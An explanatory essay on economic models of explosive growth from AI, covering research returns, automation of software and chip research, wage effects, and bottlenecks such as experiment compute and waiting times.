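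Still, an AI worker can be worth buying at a price far too high to make growth explosive. At $778,000, it would just break even against other investments. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with a 20% saving rate, the economy would grow only about 2% a year at that price, 8% at $100,000 and 30% at about $15,000. Across most of that price range, machines could do all the work while the economy grew no faster than China's did during its boom.

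### Wages

Wages could rise or fall because machines compete with workers but also make them more productive. If machines are perfect substitutes, a worker still produces $B$, and pay stagnates while output soars. If they are close but imperfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek find that pay rises rapidly even as the labor share falls to zero, because people become scarce relative to machines. Pay can fall if better robots draw investment away from tools for workers, or if the use of robots drives up the price of scarce land. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment. Automation first raises wages by letting capital do more of the work alongside people, but later it crowds workers into the few tasks that remain. In one of the paper's examples, with ten times as much capital as labor and tasks that are hard to substitute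 for one another, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterward drop by about 85%. In Hanson's model, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices, although people's total income could still rise quickly if they kept a constant share of the capital.

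## What changes when human-level AI also does the research?

With technology fixed, AI workers can raise growth only to a steady rate, which depends on their price and on how much the economy saves. If some of them do research, technology improves too, so each machine and AI worker produces more. The extra output pays for more machines, AI workers and research. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on the sum of the returns to research ($r$) and the returns to accumulable inputs ($d$).

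### Why the sum has to exceed 1

Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy whose output depends on technology, $A$, and on a stock, $K$, of everything that investment can build, AI workers included:

$$Y = AK^{d}.$$

The economy spends one share of its output, $s_K$, on adding to this stock and another share, $s_A$, on research:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = s_K Y, \qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\phi}(s_A Y)^{\lambda}.$$

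The research equation is the semi-endogenous one that fits the past century, except that research effort is now the number of AI researchers the budget can buy. Research effort therefore grows as fast as output.

Suppose output is growing by 10% a year. Could it go on growing at exactly that rate?

1. Investment grows by 10% a year along with output, so in the long run $K$ does too. That contributes $d \times 10\%$ to the growth of output.
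2. Research spending also grows by 10% a year. Technology grows at $r$ times the growth of research effort, so it contributes $r \times 10\%$.
3. Output therefore grows by $(r+d) \times 10\%$.

If $r+d$ is exactly 1, inputs that grow by 10% yield output that grows by 10%, and growth is steady. If it is 1.32, the same 10% yields output growth of 13.2%, which makes the inputs grow faster, so no steady rate is possible. If it is below 1, output grows more slowly than its inputs and growth fades.

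The equations also show how quickly growth speeds up. Technology's growth rate is proportional to $A^{-\phi}Y^{\lambda}$. The growth rate of $K$ is proportional to $Y/K$, which equals $A^{1/d}Y^{1-1/d}$. Better technology lowers the first rate, because ideas get harder to find, and raises the second, because each machine yields more. The economy therefore moves toward a path on which the two rates rise or fall together. Putting them in a fixed ratio and eliminating $A$ gives

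$$\text{growth rate of } Y \;\propto\; Y^{(r+d-1)/(r/\lambda+d)}.$$

The exponent is positive when $r+d$ exceeds 1, and growth is then superexponential, with a finite-time singularity at the end.

### Three economies

The table uses $r = 0.32$, the estimate from US history, and sets λ at 1. Each economy starts out growing by 10% a year.

| | $d = 1$ | $d = 0.95$ | $d = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r + d$ | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
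| Eventual effect on output of doubling $K$ and research effort | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Change in the growth rate per doubling of output | +18% | +16% | −6% |
| Years until growth reaches 30% | 28 | 31 | never |
| Years for output to double ten times | 35 | 38 | 100 |

When $d$ is 1, investment can copy the whole economy. At 0.95, inputs in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, account for 5% of output, and their scarcity hardly matters. At 0.6, they account for 40%, and the better technology can't make up for their scarcity.

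The dividing line is $d = 0.68$, so the share of income going to natural resources would have to rise from under 5% to more than 32% before growth began to slow. That could happen if resources turned out to be hard to replace, but Trammell and Korinek point out that a substantial period of acceleration would come first.

The time needed to reach 30% growth depends far more on the starting rate than on the difference between the first two columns. If growth were 3% when AI took over the research, the economy with $d$ at 1 would need 124 years to reach 30%. The starting rate depends largely on the price of AI workers. At $100,000 each, growth would start at about 8%, and research would take another 38 years to raise it to 30%.

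The parallelization penalty also affects the timing. The condition depends only on $r$, the ratio of λ to φ, so it can still hold when λ is low. But with $r$ held at 0.32, cutting λ from 1 to 0.5 lengthens the wait in the first column from 28 years to 34, and cutting it to 0.1 lengthens the wait to 88.

### More researchers, not better ones

The derivation holds even if AI researchers are no cleverer than people. Research effort is the number of researchers times the quality of each one. If the quality cap holds, quality is constant, and all the growth in effort comes from adding researchers.

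Raising the cap once wouldn't change the condition either. If every AI researcher became twice as productive, technology would advance $2^{\lambda}$ times as fast for the same budget. That could bring explosive growth forward by years, but it would leave $r$ and $d$ unchanged, so an economy that didn't meet the condition before still wouldn't. The condition does require that the thousandth and the millionth researcher of the same quality still add something, and that output can pay for them.

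### How Davidson altered the standard models

Davidson wrote his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated that AI that speeds up world growth roughly tenfold had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a good reason to dismiss these estimates.

He began with the models that economists use to project world output to 2100. All the models he examined take population as given, often from United Nations forecasts, and most assume that technology improves at a constant rate. More output can therefore lead to more machines, but not to more workers or, in most of the models, to more ideas. These projections can't show an explosion, whatever AI does, because they leave out the feedback loops that would cause one.

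Davidson then took models built to explain growth since 1900 and changed one assumption, letting capital substitute much more easily for labor. More ideas then lead to more output, which leads to more AI systems and so to more ideas. This restores the feedback loop that ended when birth rates fell. With plausible parameter values, the altered models predict explosive growth, even those in which ideas get harder to find. The models agree partly because they share this mechanism, so the agreement of many models is weaker evidence than it seems.

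His own estimates are much more cautious than the models' predictions. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century above 30% and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth above one third, for an overall chance above 10%. The economists in the survey he consulted were far more skeptical. Their average forecast for growth per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every one of them was at least 90% sure it would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the 20th century and didn't mention AI.

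### Automating one part at a time

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones separate the effects of automating goods and automating ideas.

If machines make all the goods while technology improves at a constant rate for unrelated reasons, the result is an AK economy with ever better machines. Its growth rate keeps rising, but output is finite on every date. If machines also produce the new ideas, technology improves faster as the economy grows, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. In the terms used above, $d$ is 1, so any positive $r$ is enough for this to happen.

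If σ between tasks is 1, a singularity doesn't require full automation. AI only has to do a large enough share of tasks, because machines can make up in quantity for the tasks they can't do. In one of the paper's examples, half the tasks in production and half in research are enough, but the example assumes that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than the US record implies. With $r$ at 0.32, the same formula requires AI to do all research tasks and 68% of production tasks, or half of research tasks and 84% of production tasks. The published proof contains a mistake, which Charles Jones has acknowledged, crediting Trammell with a correct proof. When σ is below 1, Aghion, Jones and Jones find that any tasks left to humans hold growth back.

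They also model a superintelligence that improves itself, which the quality cap rules out. Their other examples reach a singularity without it.

### If people still do the production

AI might take over research long before it can do physical work such as bricklaying or cooking. Trammell and Korinek find that growth could then stay bounded because $d$ is small. If production needs people and machines together, a fixed workforce limits what extra machines can add. Long-run output is then proportional to $A$ times the number of workers, so only better technology can raise it. This is equivalent to setting $d$ to zero, so growth explodes only if $r$ exceeds 1. In the textbook formula, with capital's exponent at one third, $r$ only has to exceed two thirds. The estimate of $r$, about one third, is below both thresholds.

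Aghion, Jones and Jones do get a singularity when machines produce all the ideas and people make the goods. The two results are consistent because that example requires each discovery to make technology grow faster in absolute terms, even with the same number of machines and after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. When λ is 1, this is the same as requiring $r$ to exceed 1.

Automating only research would still raise growth. Without population growth, technical progress would eventually fade, as it would today. If population grew by 1% a year, automation would raise long-run productivity growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, because the extra output from better technology would now fund more research.

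The more interesting effect is temporary. Spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US output, so research computing could expand a great deal before a shortage of people to build the chips held it back. At the recent pace of one doubling every ten months, computing power grows 64-fold in five years. If research effort rose 64-fold and stayed there, productivity would eventually be about 3.8 times as high as otherwise, roughly the gain from a century of progress at 1.3% a year. This assumes that AI researchers can do all the research without more laboratories. Even a much smaller increase in research effort might be enough to produce machines that could take over production, at which point $d$ would jump and the shortage of people would no longer hold back growth.

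### Is 0.32 the right number for AI?

The estimate of $r$ describes human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI research might do better. Unlike ten people's minds, the processing power of ten computers can be combined to run one larger system. The parallelization penalty might be smaller for such a system, and it might combine more existing ideas at once than a brain can hold.

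Copying could also help. As more of the population went into research, the average ability of researchers may have fallen, which would make ideas look harder to find than they are. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that corrects for this and puts $r$ at about 0.6. A lab could avoid the problem by copying its best researcher, if the quality cap is set at the level of the best human researchers rather than a merely capable one. Even at 0.6, research-only automation falls short in both versions, since adding one third for capital gives only 0.93. Only the much higher returns that some estimates find for software and computer chips would change that result.

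Automating research might still not make growth explode. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare research to fishing for ideas in a pond. AI might be better at fishing, especially if people struggle because they now have so much to learn before they reach the frontier, but it can't restock the pond. Trammell and Korinek add that inventors learn from use. Engineers improve turbines partly by learning from failures in power stations, and a million virtual engineers would have to wait for the same failures. If progress depends on such information, the limiting input grows with the economy, not with computing power.

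When production is automated too, growth can keep accelerating even if the estimate of $r$ is far too high. With $d$ at 0.95, any $r$ above 0.05 is enough, so the estimate could be six times too high. The speed of the acceleration is much more sensitive to $r$. At $r = 0.1$, growth would take about 140 years to rise from 10% to 30%. Someone pessimistic about research could therefore accept that the condition for acceleration holds and still expect no explosive growth for generations, unless AI workers were cheap enough for growth to start near 30%.

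Another weak step is how technology enters the production function. In $Y = AK^d$, an economy short of new ideas can compensate with more machines. If it needed technology and machines in fixed proportions, slow research would hold back everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu show that $r$ would then have to exceed one half even with full replication, so 0.32 would not be enough. They prefer the first form, which Bloom and colleagues also used to estimate $r$, so the estimate is at least consistent with the formula.

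### Theories in which more researchers don't help

Fully endogenous models offer an alternative to the semi-endogenous explanation for a century of steady growth. In these models, a constant population can keep technology growing at a constant rate forever. Their defenders must therefore explain why growth did not speed up as the number of researchers rose, and that explanation may also apply to AI researchers.

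Research might hardly run in parallel at all. If experiments have to follow one another, technology can't grow faster than some ceiling, however many people work on it. Data on growth and research effort can't easily rule this out, because they determine only the ratio of λ to φ, not each value separately. In that case, automating research would only bring the economy to its ceiling sooner. Trammell and Korinek reply that better computers might raise the ceiling, though they consider the size of that effect speculative for now.

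A second explanation concerns incentives. A company invests in a better process because it expects to profit until a rival finds a better one. If inventions came every week, nobody would recover the cost. In a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines do the first step of each invention and people do the second. Faster machines can lower growth by making the second step unprofitable. This problem limits the research that firms would pay for, but it applies much less to research that governments fund.

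The economist Pietro Peretto offers another mechanism, in which new firms keep appearing and spread the research budget ever more thinly. Davidson finds its implications hard to believe, since the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. But he credits the model with avoiding a problem with most rival models, which produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, much as $r+d$ would have to equal exactly 1 here. Semi-endogenous models also avoid this problem, by tying steady growth to a growing population, and Davidson gives that explanation about a 75% chance of being right.

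If he is wrong and technology can only improve at a constant rate, growth would still accelerate, but slowly, once machines did all the production. With technology improving by 1.3% a year, growth would take more than 80 years to rise from 10% to 30%.

### How far outside the data?

In the table's first economy, output is 65 times its starting level by the time growth reaches 30%. Better technology accounts for surprisingly little of that increase. Productivity rises only about 2.8 times, as much as it would in nearly eight decades of ordinary progress, so the estimate of $r$ doesn't have to hold over an unfamiliar range of productivity. But the economy also has about 24 times as many machines and AI workers as at the start, and there is no data on whether output keeps pace when an economy multiplies its workforce that much within three decades.

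Davidson argues that ruling out a growth rate because it is unprecedented would have misled people before. Growth of 0.3% a year was new in 1400, and 3% was new around 1900. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. After the first farming societies, growth rates rose roughly 30-fold before a new bottleneck, the supply of people, stopped the acceleration. If bottlenecks appear about once per 30-fold rise, that chance is 40%. But one past bottleneck is very weak evidence of how often they occur. They settle on a lower figure, between 10% and 33%, after considering the likeliest candidates: land, energy and the time it takes to build physical capital.

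## Can AI that improves software and chips set off growth everywhere?

The $r$ of about one third is an average over the whole US economy, and it is too low for automated research alone to make growth explode. Software and computer chips have improved much faster for the effort put into them. AI workers are themselves made of software and chips, so progress in either yields more AI workers, some of which can do research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out when this feedback would speed up growth across the whole economy.

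### One workforce, three kinds of research

Their model has three research sectors. Software research reduces the computing that each AI worker needs, chip research gets more computing from each dollar, and general research improves the technology that everyone else uses. A fourth sector produces goods and services. All four draw on the same AI workforce, and its size is

$$E = S \times H \times K,$$

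where $S$ is the efficiency of software, $H$ is the performance of chips per dollar and $K$ is the amount invested in chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers, and firms can put them to work on software, chips or bookkeeping. None of them has to be better than a capable person. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this a labor explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence.

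A simple version of the model shows where the condition for explosive growth comes from. Suppose σ between tasks is 1 and the number of people is fixed. AI does a share $f$ of the work in each sector, so 1% more AI labor in a sector raises its total effort by $f$ percent. Now let the AI workforce grow by 10% a year.

1. Effort in software research grows by $f_S \times 10\%$, and software improves $r_S$ times as fast as that.
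2. Chips improve by $r_H f_H \times 10\%$ in the same way.
3. General technology improves by $r_A f_A \times 10\%$. If capital's exponent in production is one third, output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology, because extra output pays for extra machines. AI labor in production adds another $f_Y \times 10\%$. Investment in chips grows along with output.

The growth of the AI workforce is the sum of all three contributions. If they add up to more than the original 10%, growth speeds up, so the condition is

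$$r_S f_S + r_H f_H + (f_Y + 1.5\, r_A f_A) > 1.$$

The first two terms represent the technological feedback loop, and the bracket represents the economic one. The idea is the same with more sectors and more links between them, but the condition becomes that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of these links exceeds 1.

### How little automation is enough

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give each kind of research a difficulty, equal to $1/r$. Their values are 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research, so $r$ is 1, 5 and 0.32 respectively. The table shows the share of the work AI would have to do, assuming it did the same share in every sector listed and nothing elsewhere.

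| Where AI does the work | Total at share $f$ | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | $7.48f$ | 13% |
| Software and chip research | $6f$ | 17% |
| Chip research only | $5f$ | 20% |
| General research and production | $1.48f$ | 67% |
| Software research only | $f$ | 100% only reaches the threshold |

If AI improved only software, the total would be at most 1, and only if AI did all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency would then double the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling would take twice the effort, so every doubling would take the same amount of time.

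The low percentages come mostly from chips, which supply two thirds of the total in the first row. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) that an $r$ of about 5 for chips counts all the inputs to chip research, including equipment. They assume human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, so AI would have to do a third of the thinking to reach 20% of the total. They also expect $r$ to fall as the easier improvements run out, and they give some weight to experts who believe that current chip technology is nearing fundamental limits. If $r$ for chips were 1, AI would need to do half the work in software and chip research, or 29% of the work everywhere.

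All these figures assume that σ between tasks is 1, which is generous. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while the world's AI computing grows 3.3-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the AI workforce about tenfold a year. If AI did 5% of general research and production, the formula implies that output would eventually grow by more than 18% a year. If the economy instead needed every task in fixed proportions, automating 5% of people's tasks would raise output once, by about 5%. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

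### Why the condition gives no date

Suppose AI does 25% of chip research, which is above the 20% threshold, and nothing else. Chips start out improving by 30% a year, and λ is 1, so extra researchers don't get in each other's way. The rate of improvement is then proportional to $H^{0.05}$. That rate would take 60 years to rise tenfold, and by then chips would have to be $10^{20}$ times better, which is almost certainly physically impossible. If AI did all the chip research, from the same starting rate, the tenfold increase would take less than four years and need chips only 18 times better. Both cases meet the condition, but only the second would matter much in practice.

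In the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI does all the software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. When its pace is set by trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The total in the condition is $1 + 0.25 + 0.07$, or 1.32. An economy with $r$ at 0.32 and $d$ at 1 has the same total but takes 28 years just to go from 10% growth to 30%. The simulation is faster largely because software efficiency doubles in months, while output normally takes decades to double.

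The 5% matters because full automation leaves software exactly on the threshold, where its growth rate depends on how much computing is available. If people alone kept computing growing at a steady rate, software would improve faster and faster but never reach a singularity. Ord thinks economic models of AI have neglected this kind of growth. Once AI also contributes to chips and production, better software makes computing grow faster, which is enough to produce a singularity.

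Ord also shows that a singularity is impossible unless the time between AI generations shrinks toward zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so the equations would probably fail before the end of the six years. The simulation is evidence that growth could speed up a great deal within a few years of full software automation, if its assumptions hold, but it isn't a forecast of when that automation will arrive.

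### Software on a fixed stock of chips

Firms can use better software at once, but new chip factories take years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, therefore concentrate on a loop that runs on software alone. With the stock of chips fixed, the number of AI researchers is proportional to $S$. Putting that into the research equation gives

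$$\text{growth rate of } S \;\propto\; S^{-\phi} \times S^{\lambda} = S^{\lambda-\phi}.$$

The growth rate rises only if $λ > φ$, which means $r > 1$. Investment can't add to any input, so $d = 0$ and the condition $r + d > 1$ reduces to this one.

Estimating $r$ requires measures of progress and research effort. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for several kinds of software, measuring progress by how much less computing a program needs to perform equally well. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, the estimates were about 0.8 for chess engines, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization) and 3.5 for problem solvers. The estimate was about 1.4 for programs that learn to recognize pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. A loop would fizzle out with the returns of chess engines but accelerate sharply with those of problem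 solvers.

In 2025 Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ for three subfields of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges that Chan and colleagues report are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last range lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the three subfields to get a λ of 1.40 and a φ of 1.01, then calculate what would happen after full automation. The first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, the recent pace, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before. Within about 17 months, software would be roughly 370 times as efficient as at the start, and progress would be ten times faster than today. The calculation assumes that $r$ stays constant throughout.

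A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time more than doubles the rate of discovery, although researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. One likely reason is that computing power grew along with the number of authors, so some of the progress attributed to people may have come from more computing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make $r$ look too high. Even if $r$ is right, λ affects the timing. With a λ of 0.5 instead of 1.40, the tenfold speedup would take 44 months.

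Estimates of $r$ could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and they may miss some of the value of more capable AI. Counting authors could bias an estimate in either direction, because it's hard to tell which neighboring fields contributed.

The value of 1 that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use for software is therefore reasonable, but the evidence can't show whether the true value is above or below the threshold. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a chance of about 50% that software alone could sustain an acceleration. This rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip designs, and about 90% if robots build the chips too. In all three cases, they assume that people don't slow progress through regulation or caution. Tom Davidson is also an author of the other two papers on the feedback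 loop, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

### How much research does AI do now?

Most of the evidence on how far the loop has formed comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite other Anthropic figures, according to which AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate that work. OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, and Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

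In the condition for explosive growth, $f$ equals the share of research spending that goes to AI labor when σ is 1 and a company spends its budget efficiently. None of these figures measures that share. AI could write 80% of a company's code and still account for a small part of its research costs, most of which might go to experiments and salaries. The companies haven't published a breakdown that would show AI's share. Code is also only part of research, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

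Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI benchmarks. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. They put the return to research at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The loop can then sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips only if those 7 points also triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

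To see how close AI is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If so, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Meeting the threshold would have required the 16 points to raise research effort more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by the research group METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which implies 2% to 4% per point.

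They conclude that, as of September 2026, the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. The calculation is very rough. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one of the estimates they list, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the engineers' 9%. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the last four points had doubled productivity, each would have added 19%.

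A separate calculation from their figures suggests the opposite. They estimate that a one-point gain in the index is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more AI workers. AI labor would have to take up at least half of all research spending for each point to raise research effort by 15%. They think its share is probably still low, although the underlying estimates date from 2023. On balance, the loop seems likely to be real but below the threshold. Chan and colleagues agree that it hasn't reached the threshold so far and think the newest systems are probably getting close.

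### When the loop stays inside the laboratory

A self-sustaining loop in AI research might do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad ones that most jobs require. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, which AI can practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Skills such as judging a medical case or managing a building site may depend on data that is slow to collect, so they might improve much more slowly.

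The loop could also stall within software. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI cut one step's use to zero but couldn't improve the other, total efficiency would only double. Progress would be fast at first, then stop until people improved the remaining step or AI learned to do so.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. Software and mathematics could then advance very quickly while messier fields moved slowly. In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, this would mean a high $f$ in software research and a very low $f$ in general research and production. AI workers could multiply rapidly, but most of the world's output would still come from work they couldn't do.

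## Does research go faster just because there are more researchers?

A thousand times as many researchers would not make discoveries a thousand times as fast. Some would repeat each other's work, some would wait for a colleague's result, and many would need a laboratory or a computer that someone else was using. These losses matter a great deal under a quality cap, because better researchers can't make up for them.

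The exponent λ combines them into one number. When research effort rises by a factor of $n$, the pace of discovery immediately rises by a factor of $n^{\lambda}$. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase. Its last column assumes that productivity was growing 1.3% a year before the increase, that $r$ is 0.32, and that the number of researchers stays constant afterward.

| λ | Immediate speedup | Time for productivity to double |
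|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 weeks |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 3 years |
| 0.25 | 5.6 times | 13 years |

At 1.3% a year, doubling takes 53 years, so even the bottom row is a big improvement. In all three cases, the extra researchers eventually make productivity about nine times as high as it would have been without them, because that gain depends only on $r$. A low λ delays this gain. The growth record is consistent with all three rows because it determines $r$ but not λ.

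AI researchers might duplicate each other's work more than people do, since copies of one model would tend to have the same ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) discusses the worry that scientists who use similar AI tools will converge on the same questions. It cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by about 5%. That loss of variety is small, though the scientists who used AI may have published more even without it. AI can also spread researchers out. After AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown. And a company running a million AI researchers could give them different questions, which nobody can do with the world's scientists.

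### Waiting for results

Suppose a fifth of a project consists of waiting for cells to grow or materials to age. If AI does everything else $n$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/n}.$$

The speedup is 3.6 when $n$ is 10 and 4.98 when $n$ is 1,000, and it can never exceed five. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel.

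Suppose a drug needs five years of design, laboratory work and analysis, then five years of following patients. If AI cut the first part to almost nothing, the drug would arrive in about five years instead of ten. Extra researchers couldn't speed up development by more than that factor of two, because following patients would still take five years.

But a company could test many drugs at the same time. A thousand trials with 3,000 patients each would need three million patients, so patients would soon become the scarce input. Choosing experiments better would help. If one candidate in ten succeeds today and AI could pick candidates so well that half succeeded, the same trials would yield five times as many drugs, though the trials would still take five years.

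Waiting slows research most when researchers need the result of one trial to design the next. In twenty years they can finish two rounds at the old speed and four at the new one, however many trials they run in parallel. Only a simulation good enough to replace the trial would shorten the wait. Building one seems hardest where it would be most useful, because simulations depend on what researchers already know. Bazzichi and colleagues cite evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and at firms with enough expertise to weed out false positives.

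### The steps that stay slow

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a long list of tasks, some for people and some for machines. Progress depends on the amount $x_j$ of each task that gets done:

$$R = \left(\int_0^1 x_j^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\,dj\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

With σ below 1, the scarcest tasks hold back the rest. A laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks to get the fastest progress. Now let AI cut the cost of some tasks to a fraction $c$ of what it was, and let $S$ be the share of today's research spending that goes to all the others. Jones's results then amount to

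$$\text{speedup} = \left(S + (1-S)\,c^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

The table uses his central value of 0.5 for σ. It also uses his assumption that people account for two thirds of research spending, which is roughly the share in official figures for the US and other rich countries.

| Tasks that AI makes cheaper | $S$ | 1,000 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 0.83 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
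| Everything machines do now | 0.67 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| That and 25% of people's tasks | 0.50 | 3.8 | 4 |
| That and 50% of people's tasks | 0.33 | 8.0 | 9 |
| That and 90% of people's tasks | 0.07 | 108 | 225 |

Jones's formula contains only the ratio of a machine's productivity to its cost, although he usually writes about machines that become more intelligent. A machine researcher of ordinary ability at a thousandth of the price therefore has the same effect as one that is a thousand times as productive at the original price. The limits in the table apply with or without the quality cap.

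The speed of research depends most on how many kinds of task AI can do. Research can't become ten times as fast unless AI takes over about half of people's research tasks, however much AI improves. If AI does 60% of those tasks, research machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but only about ten times as productive if it does 80%. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

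Jones's formula allows a larger speedup than Amdahl's law. If a fifth of spending goes to tasks that AI can't make cheaper, the maximum speedup is 25, compared with five under Amdahl's law when a fifth of the time is spent waiting. The maximum is five times higher because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more of the slow tasks. It can hire more technicians and buy more microscopes, but it can't shorten pregnancy in mice. Jones also assumes that prices stay the same. If every laboratory tried to buy more microscopes at once, microscope prices would rise and the speedup would fall back toward five.

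Jones supports his choice of σ with a study he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor wrote on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Tasks were complements in all of them, and the median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. The study compared teams made up of different people, so we have to assume its result also holds for machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up in proportion. This is good evidence that speeding up one task does little to speed up research as a whole, but it tells us much less about AI that takes over most tasks. In that case, his own formula allows a speedup of more than a hundredfold.

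The speedups are also temporary if ideas get harder to find. If $r$ is 0.32, a lasting 2.25-fold rise in effective research would eventually leave productivity only 30% higher than otherwise, and a 225-fold rise would leave it nearly six times as high.

### Chips for experiments

AI research involves little physical work, but it uses a lot of computing power because researchers test ideas by training trial models. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to the final training of its models. If the number of AI researchers grew much faster than the number of chips, each researcher would have fewer experiments to learn from.

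Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for missing chips. They collected staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training budgets for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing will buy much more computing per employee. They estimated σ from the strength of that response.

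The first version of the estimate counts raw computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheap input can replace an expensive one. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

The second version counts experiments close in size to each company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests they couldn't easily replace them with more researchers. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for left and right shoes.

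The next table shows how much research effort would rise if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold and the chips stayed the same, assuming the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Version | σ | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing | 2.58 | 330 times |
| Raw computing, 2020 onward | 1.49 | 160 times |
| Raw computing, different price measure | 0.89 | 16 times |
| Large experiments | about 0 | none |

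Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the third row puts σ at 0.89, on the other side of 1, though only by about one standard error. At that value, research effort has a ceiling of about 325 times its starting level, so a loop could run for a long time before reaching it.

Neither version is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if it were constant. If it changed, both estimates could be off, and the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year. If the first version were correct, controlling for the size of the training runs should also have left σ unchanged, but σ fell to zero. Cunningham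 and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labor and computing, though they expect this to be expensive.

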